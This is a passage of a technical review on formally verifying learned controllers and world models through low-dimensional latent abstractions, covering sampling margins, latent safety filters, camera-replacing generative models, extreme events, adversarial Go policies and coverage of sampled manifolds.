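Their main theorem then works like behavioural inclusion. If every path from a latent cell reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe cell, every state in the domain that encodes into that cell also reaches the goal safely, with confidence at least 1 − δ, which is at least 99.99 percent in the experiments. This confidence level accounts for the risk that the random points in step 2 make an unsafe region look too small. It does not cover the possibility that B is too small or that c misses some possible successors.

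### Where the ambient dimension comes back

The margin ε has to cover whatever the random points missed. Reed and colleagues take their formula for it from earlier work by Lew and colleagues. With N samples, ambient dimension n, latent dimension p and an encoder that stretches distances by at most a factor L, it is

ε = L · [ (vₙ / (N·vₚ)) · log((4L√n)ⁿ / δ) ]^(1/p)

where vₖ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. The exponent contains only the latent dimension, which looks like very good news for the low-dimensional argument.

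The margin this formula gives looks too small. With L = 1, N = 500,000, δ = 0.0001 and two latent dimensions, it is about 0.006 for a system with 3 variables and 0.00016 for one with 26. Sampling a 26-dimensional region should not be forty times more accurate than sampling a three-dimensional one.

The trouble seems to be the exponent. The derivation needs a lower bound on the probability that a random sample lands within ε/(2L) of a given point on the region's boundary. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, this probability is at most (ε/2L)ⁿ, but the formula uses a bound proportional to εᵖ, which is far larger when ε is small. With n in the exponent, the margin is at least about

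2L · [ (1/N) · log((4L√n)ⁿ / δ) ]^(1/n)

which comes to 0.06 for 3 variables and 1.4 for 26. The region itself has radius 1, so a margin of 1.4 would make the whole latent space unsafe.

Reed and colleagues avoid most of this in practice by using known relations between the variables to sample only physically possible states, rather than the full 26-dimensional region. For the robot, that means choosing a position and computing the 24 distance readings from it, so the samples fill a two-dimensional set. A smooth map from two dimensions would need a margin of only about 0.01 for each unit of stretching. Low intrinsic dimension therefore reduces the sampling this step needs, but only because the relation between position and readings is already known. However, the readings jump when a beam passes the edge of an obstacle, so no finite L bounds the stretching of the combined map from position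 to latent point.

Reed and colleagues explain that the constant B can be bounded using a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the dynamics stretch distances. But the dynamics are unknown, so a user has to assume the Lipschitz constant or estimate it from samples, and an estimate can be too low.

They also assume that the true function is within 10⁻¹⁰ of some function that their Gaussian process can represent exactly. Such a function exists for any continuous dynamics on a bounded domain, but its norm may be enormous, so the assumption does not justify any particular value of B.

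### Three test systems

Reed and colleagues compressed each of their systems to two latent dimensions. The times and percentages are averages over five trials.

| System | Variables that determine the rest | Time to build the abstraction (seconds) | Latent volume verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 3 | 495 ± 150 | 100% |
| 6 variables | 3 | 1,817 ± 731 | 100% |
| 6 variables, one obstacle | 3 | 4,227 ± 4,266 | 47% ± 11% |
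| 26 variables (robot) | 2 | 6,239 ± 2,138 | 48% ± 4% |

The three-variable system is the only one where the encoder has to reduce the number of variables even though the state has no redundancy. Each step rotates the first two variables by an angle that depends on the third, then multiplies all three by 0.7. Anyone with the equations can prove in a few lines that every state reaches the goal, a small box around zero, within six steps, but the test is harder for a method that has only data.

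An abstraction that Reed and colleagues learned directly in three dimensions failed. Uncertainty about slow-moving variables added transitions from cells to themselves, so the model contained paths that never reached the goal. The latent coordinates mix slow and fast variables, which removed these loops. The encoder helped by providing better coordinates rather than by reducing the number of cells.

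The six-variable system adds three variables that are sines and cosines of the original ones, so its states still form a three-dimensional set. Reed and colleagues also tried a coarse abstraction in all six dimensions. After 3,064 seconds, it verified that the system stays in its domain, but it verified goal reachability only for states already in the goal. The latent abstraction verified everything in less time.

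This comparison favours the encoder for two reasons besides dimension. The six-dimensional grid covers combinations of angle, sine and cosine that cannot occur, and the direct method still has the slow-variable problem that made it fail in three dimensions. With an obstacle, the latent method took longer on average than the direct run did, and its time varied greatly between trials.

Merging states also makes the classification less accurate when there is an obstacle. Of the trajectories that started in cells the model checker classified as certain to fail, only about 40 percent hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely. The guarantee covers only the cells classified as certain to succeed.

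The main result is a reduction from 26 dimensions to 2 for the robot, but its position already provides two sufficient coordinates. The learned latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. An engineer who knows the room could place the grid directly over the robot's position and compute the readings for each cell. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can recover two known coordinates from 26 numbers, but not that it can find two coordinates for a system that otherwise seems to need 26.

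Even with two dimensions, the computation took about two hours. In one run, building the initial abstraction took 681 seconds, and ten rounds of splitting cells took most of the rest. Model checking took less than a second per round. Nearly all the time went into bounding the Gaussian process's outputs, so the number of cells did not make this problem slow.

The 48 percent is a share of latent volume, not of the robot's possible positions. The remaining volume contains starting points from which the robot actually fails and others for which the abstraction is too coarse, especially where the readings jump. The model also omits sensor noise, which would spread the observations into all 26 dimensions. Reed and colleagues list this noise as an open problem.

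### Treating the model's error as a margin

A verifier can also accept that the latent model is only approximately right and account for its largest error. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, call this approximate conjugacy. Let E be the encoder, f the true dynamics and g the latent model. The forward error γ is the largest value, over all states x in the domain, of

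‖E(f(x)) − g(E(x))‖

which compares moving first and encoding afterwards with encoding first and moving in the latent space. They also define a backward error, which carries the latent prediction back to the original space and compares it with the true next state there.

The forward error γ measures how set-valued the latent dynamics are. In the example with z = x + y, the successors of z = 0 range from −1.1 to 1.1, so even the best single-valued model has γ = 1.1. If γ is small, a grid in the latent space can be made sound by expanding each cell's predicted successors by γ in every direction.

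Lutkus and colleagues use certificate functions instead of a grid. One kind, a barrier function φ, is positive at latent points that the user wants to certify, and the latent model must never make it fall faster than at the rate αφ. As φ approaches zero, its allowed rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the model cannot cross the boundary. For the true system in continuous time, the corresponding bound is

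dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

where γ is now the largest error in the latent point's rate of change, and L is the steepest slope of φ. When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ can fall no further. With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the true system may cross the original boundary by up to 0.1 but no more.

This theorem is stronger than a statement about a learned model because it applies to the true system under its real controller. It requires no cells, but it requires a bound on γ that holds at every state in an n-dimensional domain. A test set gives only the largest error among the states tested. Computing the bound with a grid over the original space would again require computation exponential in n, which the encoder was supposed to avoid.

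The certified region must also avoid every latent point that some unsafe state shares. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show why a small model error cannot replace this condition. Their example has two coordinates. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, and x₂ grows exponentially without ever affecting x₁. The state is safe while

1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0

They allow any positive weight on x₂. Suppose x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ grows by a factor of e per second. A run that starts at x₂ = 0 is safe forever, but one that starts at x₂ = 0.01 becomes unsafe after about 4.6 seconds. The latent point is 0 throughout both runs, and the latent model predicts it perfectly, so γ = 0.

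No monitor that receives only the latent point and the control input can distinguish these runs. Reed and colleagues' construction would not give a false guarantee here, but it would not verify anything either, because every latent point corresponds to some unsafe state and so every cell would count as unsafe. Mootz and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues have observed failures of learned latent safety filters on hardware too.

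Mootz and colleagues then ask when a discarded variable is harmless. They write h(x) for the true safety margin, which is negative when the state is unsafe, and define the fiber defect D as the largest drop in h between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent point. If φ never exceeds h at the reference states, then

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

at all times. The lower bound is negative, so it doesn't yet prove safety. The user has to raise the barrier by both margins and then check that it still satisfies its own condition.

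The defect stays finite if the discarded variable contracts. Suppose x₂ changes at the rate 0.2x₁ − 2x₂, and x₁ stays between −1 and 1. If x₂ starts between −0.1 and 0.1, it remains there, because at either end the −2x₂ term pulls it towards zero at least as strongly as the 0.2x₁ term can push it outwards. Treating x₂ as 0 then requires a safety margin of at most 0.1. Mootz and colleagues prove for linear systems, under some further conditions, that the margin is finite exactly when the safety-relevant discarded part is detectable, meaning it either decays on its own or affects the latent point.

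They also trained several encoders for a cart that balances a pole. The fiber defect indicated which encoders had a useful bound, but the model error did not. This matters because prediction error is the usual measure of a good world model. However, the defect is defined only over reachable states, so a user needs to know something about the reachable set before the certificate can help bound that set.

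Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, tried the approach on a larger system, a simulated quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. They encoded its 16 state variables in an 8-dimensional latent space. Because sensors never give the exact state, they represented the possible states by a zonotope, a convex shape that is symmetric about its centre, and computed a latent zonotope guaranteed to contain the encodings of all those states. The controller then checked the worst point in the latent zonotope instead of a single estimate. The quadrotor and load passed through the gate in all five flights, compared with one in five when the controller checked only the estimated state.

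These flights are encouraging, but Wu and colleagues say they have not yet certified the physical system. The largest model error among 547 test steps was 2.46. After they subtracted its effect, the margins for their three safety functions were −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67, and certification would require all three to be non-negative. Their controller allows for model error up to the 99.5th percentile of the data, so about one step in 200 exceeds the allowance. The zonotope check proves a property of the encoder's output for all possible current states, but it doesn't prove where the quadrotor will go next.

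### Cells only near the data

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using premise 2 of the low-dimensional argument directly. It learns a latent space from short sequences of images, divides that space into a grid, and keeps only the cells that contain encoded training data and their neighbours. The number of cells kept therefore depends on where the data lie, although the number of neighbours per cell still grows exponentially with the latent dimension.

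To find transitions, the method runs the corners of each cell through the learned latent dynamics and draws a ball around each result, with a radius that depends on how much the dynamics can stretch distances. The cell gets a transition to every cell that touches one of its balls. The method then merges every group of cells that can all reach one another, which gives a graph without cycles called a Morse graph. Its endpoints represent attractors, such as a humanoid robot standing up or lying on the floor. The cells with a path to an attractor form its estimated region of attraction.

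The construction by Aladin and colleagues does not establish a formal guarantee on the robot's long-term outcome, although they describe the result as a guarantee of that kind. The graph describes a learned network, and nothing bounds the difference between the network's predictions and the real dynamics. A real trajectory may also leave the cells that the program kept. A graph with no state for the outside omits such trajectories, whereas Reed and colleagues treat everything outside their latent domain as unsafe.

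Even for the learned network, guaranteeing that the robot stands up requires every path from a cell to end at the standing attractor. One such path is not enough, because the same cell might also have a path to lying on the floor and so belong to both attractors' regions. Morse graphs are a good way to find the main behaviours of a complicated controller, and with guaranteed error bounds and an outside state they could become part of a proof.

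### Models that replace the camera

When a controller works from camera images, the low-dimensional variables are often already known. For a car approaching a parked vehicle, they are distance and speed, while the car's camera produces thousands of pixel values. Several groups therefore keep the grid in the physical variables and train the reverse of an encoder, a generative model that produces an image from the physical state and a few extra numbers. The verifier can then follow a range of states through the image model, the controller and the equations of motion.

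*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that Katz and colleagues built a sound abstraction of this kind in 2022, for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The state has two variables, the distance from the centreline and the heading error. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that resemble its training data, on images from a flight simulator. Their network takes the state and two latent numbers, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. Each image has 128 pixels, but the state space has only two dimensions, and they divided it into 128 × 128 cells.

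Cai and colleagues later applied a similar method to emergency braking, with 10,000 cells for distance and speed. Their program left 38 percent of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues returned to the same problem by simulating many runs to find crashes, computing guaranteed bounds forwards from the starting cell, and computing backwards from the unsafe states to find which states could lead to them.

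| Camera model | Verifier | Verified cells | Cells with a crash or failure | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the undecided cells in the last row, the program had not yet analysed 1,822.

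These results show that difficulty depends on the computing time per cell as well as the number of cells. The grayscale problem has only two state variables, but it took an average of about six GPU-minutes per cell. Adding a third variable with 100 divisions would bring the total to over 100,000 GPU-hours if the time per cell stayed the same.

The compute needed for verification also depends on the part of the controller that interprets images. In ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a larger network that uses attention, although the larger network judged distances more than twice as accurately.

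More recently, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) objected to the GAN's latent vector, calling it "harmful for verification" in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Its entries have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range for them, and the resulting set of images can be much larger than the set the camera would produce. They removed the latent vector, so their model generates exactly one image for each state. They also trained the model so that its images lead the controller to the same actions as real ones.

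On four simulated tasks, the model's images and the resulting actions were closer to the real ones than the GAN's were. The verifier's bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Part of this improvement comes from a better model, and part from leaving out variation found in real camera images. For example, a model with one image per position cannot cover a position that looks different at noon and at dusk.

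Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent numbers but give them physical meanings, such as lighting conditions, so the verifier can cover a stated range of conditions. Their model also allows the conditions to change at every time step, which makes the proof harder but includes every case in which they stay constant. Physical meanings seem the better choice for safety, because a user can at least see which conditions the guarantee leaves out. The approach covers only conditions that someone thought to include, and each one adds an input to the problem.

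Geng and colleagues also found that the dimension still matters when all the variables are physical. On a braking task with four variables, their best method left 56 percent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. Two of those variables, the strength of the brakes and the car's basic deceleration, never appear in the image. A splitting rule based only on how each variable affects the controller's current action never split them and left 83 percent undecided. Variables the camera can't see still change where the car will be in later images, so a representation that keeps only what is visible would omit them.

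For both image models, the proofs apply to a control loop in which the model replaces the camera. Geng and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this, and both measure the difference between generated and simulated camera images only by testing. In Geng and colleagues' braking task, the controller's average action error was 0.025, on a scale where full braking is 1. Conformal methods could turn such tests into a statistical bound for similar data, but a proof for every state would need a guaranteed bound on the largest error. A verifier could then treat the error as a disturbance to the brakes and include every resulting motion in the abstraction. The proof would apply to the car with its real camera if the bound held for every scene the car might meet.

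## Do dangerous states lie near the typical ones?

An accident can be rare for at least three reasons, and each affects a low-dimensional abstraction differently. A lorry on a motorway can illustrate all three. Suppose its model has four variables and 10,000 cells, like each vehicle's model in the earlier traffic example.

### Three kinds of rare state

The lorry might cross into oncoming traffic at full speed. Recordings rarely contain such a state, but the same four variables describe it, so it lies on the same four-dimensional set as ordinary driving. If the recordings pass through only 200 of the 10,000 cells, an abstraction with just those 200 cells omits this state. An abstraction with all 10,000 includes it and takes 50 times as much computation, but that factor is constant, so the exponent is still four.

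If the lorry tips over, its roll angle, which normally stays within a degree or two, starts to change freely. Predicting what happens next then requires the roll angle and its rate of change as well as the original four variables, which raises the count from 10,000 cells to a million. A broken part or a new object also adds variables. For example, the original 10,000 cells don't describe where a pedestrian is if one steps onto the road. Adding the pedestrian's two position coordinates and two velocities to the original four variables raises the count to 100 million.

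Two lorries can also have the same position, heading and speed while only one has overheated brakes. An encoder that receives only video from the cab will probably map both to the same latent point, although one lorry might stop in 60 metres and the other in 120. The latent dynamics are then set-valued, and a sound abstraction has to use the longer distance everywhere, so it rejects many safe states. Adding brake temperature as a fifth variable would multiply the number of cells by ten.

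### How a small variation causes a large change

The roll angle appears in every recording, but it varies so little that principal component analysis would probably discard it. This standard compression method, which fluid dynamicists call proper orthogonal decomposition, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it can discard a direction that varies little but determines what happens next.

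Suppose a system has two variables, a and b, and that

next a = 0.5a + 100b

where b takes a new random value at every step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The variance of b is 0.0001. Multiplying b by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000, so b adds 1 to the variance of a at each step. The variance of a therefore settles where

var(a) = 0.25 · var(a) + 1

which gives 4/3. The variable b accounts for less than 0.01 percent of the total variance, so a user who keeps 99.99 percent of the variance would drop it. But without b, the best prediction of the next a is 0.5a, and its mean squared error is 1. The discarded variable is responsible for three quarters of the variation in the next a.

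Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, give a bound that accounts for this. If the states have a Gaussian distribution, the mean squared error from dropping directions is at most a constant times

Tr[ W_g (I − P) Wₓ (I − P)ᵀ ]

Here P is the projection that keeps the chosen directions, Wₓ describes how much the states vary in each direction, and W_g describes how sensitive the future outputs are to each direction. For a single dropped variable that is uncorrelated with the rest, the expression is its variance times its mean squared sensitivity. For b this is 0.0001 × 100² = 1, which equals the error above. Dropping a instead would give 4/3 × 0.5² = 1/3, so b matters three times as much as a.

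The product also doesn't depend on units. Measuring b in units a thousand times smaller would multiply its variance by a million, to 100, and divide its squared sensitivity by a million. Principal component analysis would then rank b far above a, although the system had not changed.

Otto and colleagues say that autoencoders also often drop sensitive directions with little variance. This is unsurprising if the autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct their inputs accurately, because omitting these directions barely changes the reconstruction error.

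One cell is enough for a thin direction if the dynamics shrink it, but not if they stretch it, as in this example. If b always stays between −0.03 and 0.03, a cell of width 0.06 contains every value. The next a can then be anywhere within 3 of 0.5a, so a sound abstraction predicts very little. Predicting the next a to within 0.1 would take 30 cells along b, even though the set's shape looks one-dimensional at any cell width above 0.06.

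In other systems, a tiny deviation grows over many steps. Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, describe a system with three variables, two slow ones, y and z, and a fast one, x, which follows

ε · dx/dt = y − x² − x³

With ε = 0.001, x changes very quickly unless the right-hand side is near zero. The state therefore stays close to the two-dimensional surface y = x² + x³ most of the time. But this surface attracts nearby states only where x is above 0 or below −2/3, and repels them in between.

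Suppose the state is at x = −1/3, a millionth away from the surface. Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to x gives −2x − 3x², which is 1/3 at this point, so the deviation grows at a rate of about 333 per unit of time. It reaches 0.1 after about 0.035 time units. The slow variables hardly change in that time, and x then moves to one of the two attracting parts of the surface, at about 0.24 or −0.91. Which one it reaches depends on which side of the surface the state was on, and an abstraction with coordinates only on the surface cannot represent this offset.

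### Bursts in fluids and networks

Farazmand and Sapsis (2017), in *A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems*, studied extreme events in the Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid flow driven by a sinusoidal force. At a Reynolds number of 40, the rate at which the fluid loses energy to friction usually stays near its average but sometimes rises suddenly. They picture the flow's state as moving on a background attractor with small unstable regions that temporarily push it away from the attractor.

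To find the trigger, they searched among flow states with average energy loss for the one whose energy input grows fastest. The solution consisted mainly of three interacting waves. In simulations, the largest of these waves lost much of its energy to the main flow just before each burst. A burst almost always followed when this wave's amplitude fell below 0.3, and almost never when it stayed above 0.5. Over nearly 100,000 predictions, the amplitude alone was enough to predict 95.6 percent of the bursts. Doubling the warning time reduced that to 82 percent.

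A single wave amplitude helps predict a burst, but it doesn't provide a low-dimensional model of the flow. An abstraction has to predict the amplitude as well as the burst, and predicting the amplitude requires the other waves. Farazmand and Sapsis note that a simulation with only the three waves departs severely from the true flow. *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (2026) associated the start of bursts in the same flow with growing disturbances that briefly align with the force.

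The bursts in this flow show that ranking coordinates by variance is inefficient. They do not show that the trigger has low variance, because the important wave is large. Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, applied the method of Otto and colleagues to the flow. They computed how the later energy loss responds to small changes in the present state, and used these sensitivities together with the variances to choose coordinates. Principal component analysis needed at least eight coordinates to predict bursts as well as two of these did. In those two coordinates, ordinary states form a ring with the bursts inside it, whereas in the two directions of greatest variance the bursts are scattered among ordinary states.

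The evidence about low variance is clearer in the second system, a network of 101 coupled units of a kind often used to model nerve cells. Each unit has two variables, x and y. The y values are about ten times smaller than the x values, so they have roughly a hundredth of the variance, and principal component analysis gives them almost no weight. Occasionally all the units fire together in a burst. The sensitive coordinates give high weight to both variables of unit 23. When its x and y have the same sign, activity grows towards a burst, and when the signs differ, the network returns to normal. Predicting a burst therefore requires y as well as x.

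Zolman and colleagues used two sensitive coordinates to train a classifier that recognised 87 percent of the states that led to a burst within 50 time units and 96 percent of the states that did not. They also used the coordinates to prevent bursts in simulation, by pushing the system slightly whenever it entered the region the classifier had marked.

These results partly support the low-dimensional argument, because a few coordinates contain most of the information about the extreme events. But they also mean that a user can estimate the right number of coordinates and then pick the wrong ones. The classifier still missed 13 percent of the states that led to a burst. The sensitivities are averages over typical trajectories, so they can miss a variable that matters only in very unusual states. If b in the earlier example affected a in only one state in a million, its average squared sensitivity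 would be 0.01 instead of 10,000.

### Unvisited states in familiar coordinates

Learned systems can also fail on states that need no new variable. A latent safety filter is a program that uses a world model to check each action before a robot takes it. If the model predicts that the action would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, the filter substitutes a safer action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe how such a filter computes the safety value V of a latent point z. Without a discount factor that helps the training converge, the rule is

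V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

where ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure. V is therefore negative if every choice of actions eventually leads to a failure. The filter never sees the real next state during this computation, only the world model's prediction.

An experiment with a simulated car demonstrates the problem. The car moves at constant speed and has three variables, two for position and one for heading. The training data contained no runs in which the car entered a dangerous rectangle. When the world model was used to predict a run into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this model would allow the car to drive into the rectangle. The rectangle lies in the same three coordinates as the rest of the map, so a low-dimensional grid could cover it easily. The model failed because it had no training data there.

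Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures:

1. Train several networks to predict the next latent point from the current one and an action.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree, after removing the part of the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the system.
3. Choose a threshold so that most transitions in held-out data fall below it.
4. Count any transition above the threshold as a failure, and compute V as before.

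In one test, the danger zone lay more than 0.6 units to either side of the centre line, and none of the 1,000 training runs entered it. The new filter correctly classified 93 percent of the safe states and 95 percent of the unsafe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted latent point looked familiar recognised just 56 percent of the unsafe states, because a world model's wrong predictions can look ordinary, as with the car that jumped to safety.

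They also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting conditions, the robot failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 percent with the new one. The new filter replaced about 38 percent of the actions, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary filter. With the new filter, 8 percent of runs ended without success or failure.

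Seo and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee zero failures. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which gives a statistical limit only on how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. A safety proof needs a limit on the opposite mistake. In the car example, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95 to 43 percent. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. Signals such as a model's uncertainty describe the model, so they are only indirect evidence about the task.

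An opponent can find unvisited states on purpose, as happened in the game of Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which had learned Go by playing against itself and was stronger than any human. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played Go badly by normal standards. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not react to the danger until it was too late. Human players could learn the trick and use it without a computer.

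The attack needed positions that self-play rarely reached, but these were still legal arrangements of stones on the usual 361 points, so it needed no new variable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations of the ring.

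Go, like the example of the lorry in the wrong lane, shows the danger of placing cells only on visited states. An exhaustive check would include the ring positions, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to check. This difficulty is unrelated to dimension, since the set of legal positions has intrinsic dimension zero.

### Adversarial images

Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to make a classifier fail, can lie on the manifold of unaltered images, although earlier research suggested that these dangerous inputs lie off it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but that searching along it also turns up misclassified images, including among synthetic letters whose manifold was known exactly. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*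 (Xiao and colleagues, 2022), attacks on real images succeeded more often when they followed an approximate manifold than when they left it, even against classifiers trained to resist attacks. This comparison depends on the approximation, because nobody knows the true manifold of real photographs.

Attacks on the manifold favour the low-dimensional argument, because cells that cover the whole manifold include the misclassified images, and a verifier that checks every cell could find them. Attacks off the manifold matter if someone can change the pixels independently. Each of the 49,152 values in the pendulum videos could then vary within a small range, so the set of possible images would have 49,152 dimensions, although the pendulum would still have two. A fixed camera with a secure connection might rule this out, but someone could put a sticker on a road sign without interfering with the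 camera. The sticker would add variables for its position, shape and colours.

### When the latent point leaves out the danger

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two real robot tasks in which a colour camera does not reveal the danger. In one, the robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter with both infrared and colour cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

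A simple classifier that used the colour camera's latent point correctly labelled the wax as safe or overheated 87 percent of the time, mostly because safe examples were common. Mutual information was a clearer measure of how little the colour image revealed about the label. The colour image supplied about 22 percent of the information needed to determine it, and the infrared image supplied about 80 percent.

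In the other task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could record a spill, but it couldn't show in advance whether the bottle held any rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model had put the probability of failure below 20 percent. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

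Kim and colleagues then made both filters more cautious, aiming to allow about 12 percent of spills. In a new test, each allowed 14 percent. But the colour-only filter, which had less information, blocked many more harmless movements. With an empty bottle, it allowed pouring in only 18 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the filter with touch.

For the wax, they kept the colour camera as the only input but also trained the model to predict infrared images. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan cools it, but the colour image still contained little information about the temperature, so the robot lifted the pan earlier than necessary on average and at less consistent temperatures.

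An encoder can also discard a danger that is plainly visible. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity and two images showing the block. An action counted as hazardous if the ball hit the block or a wall during the action or while braking afterwards.

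They divided the latent space and the actions into cells and measured the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions in cells that also contain a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid every recorded hazard only by rejecting every cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions in those cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can reject while avoiding every recorded hazard. The same reasoning applies to a finite abstraction that treats a cell as unsafe if any part of it is unsafe.

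They compared three encoders: one from a world model trained only to predict, one from a world model that also learned the safety labels, and one that learned only the safety labels. They trained a classifier for each encoder and set its threshold so that it should accept about 2 percent of hazards.

| Encoder | Numbers in latent point | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions rejected | Goals reached |
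|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 192 | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Prediction and safety | 192 | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Safety only | 20 | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the overall target, but the first accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused. Most of the other hazards involved walls, and the ball's position and velocity help to predict those. The statistical guarantee covers hazards on average, so a filter can meet it while missing one kind much more often.

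To check whether the encoders kept information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. In the prediction-only latent space, both scenes of every pair fell into the same cell, and the filter made the same decision for both. The filter with the safety encoder separated 86 percent of the pairs.

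The unsuccessful encoders had enough dimensions, since they used 192 numbers and the successful one used 20. They failed because of their training goal, which was to predict the next latent point. A block that stays still adds little to that prediction, and an encoder can make the task easier by leaving the block out. This supports low-dimensional representations in general, but it counts against reusing a world model's latent space for a safety proof.

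These results come from one maze and one type of world model. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to about 85 percent for the prediction-only encoder and 37 percent for the safety encoder. The guarantee covers random actions like those in the data, but a planner may choose hazardous actions either more or less often than they occur in the data.

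### Which dangers need more dimensions?

Many accidents can be described without extra dimensions. Two cars in an empty car park have eight variables between them, and a collision is the part of that eight-dimensional set where the cars overlap. Describing bent metal and loose parts would take many more variables, but these appear only after the impact, and a proof that the cars never collide only has to cover the motion up to first contact. The same applies to a robot arm that hits a wall or a drone that flies into a tree.

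Even when an accident does add variables, a verifier may be able to detect its beginning in the original ones. In a steady turn of radius R at speed v, the lorry tips when the sideways force at its centre of mass overcomes its weight. If the centre of mass is at height h and the wheels are a distance w apart, the inner wheels lift when

v²/R > g · w/(2h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With w and h both equal to 2 metres, the limit is 4.9 m/s². On a curve of radius 50 metres, the lorry reaches it at about 56 km/h. The four-variable model contains the speed, and the steering determines the radius. The verifier can therefore mark every state and steering input beyond this limit as unsafe, and never has to model a lorry on its side. A sudden swerve can lift the wheels earlier, so the limit would need a margin, and justifying the margin would require some analysis of the roll angle.

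This method fails when the change can't be predicted from the original variables. A tyre can burst in any of the 10,000 cells, and a pedestrian can step out near many of them. The abstraction then has to include the new variables, and the number of cells it needs depends mainly on how many such events can happen together. Suppose the lorry has 50 possible faults, each of which adds two variables.

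| Faults at the same time | Combinations | Cells for each combination | Total cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 1 | 50 | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 1,225 | 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 19,600 | 10¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |

With at most one fault, the abstraction is large but possible to compute. With up to three, it's about as large as the grid for a system with 14 variables. An engineer can justify a limit of one fault if the faults are independent and the lorry stops soon after the first, but a single collision or fire can cause many faults at once.

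Unvisited states only slightly weaken the low-dimensional argument, provided that the cells cover the full range of the d coordinates and not only the data. If the coordinates merge distinct states, the remedy is usually to choose better coordinates, perhaps a few more of them, and sometimes to add another sensor. Faults and new objects that can appear without warning and in combination weaken the argument much more, because they increase d.

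## How much does a manifold estimated from samples cover?

If a verifier places cells only where samples have landed, the cells contain the whole set only when every cell that the set touches has received at least one sample. Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, derive how many samples this takes. Suppose the set touches N cells, and a new sample lands in each of them with probability at least p. After m independent samples, the probability that a particular cell is still empty is at most

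(1 − p)ᵐ ≤ e^(−pm)

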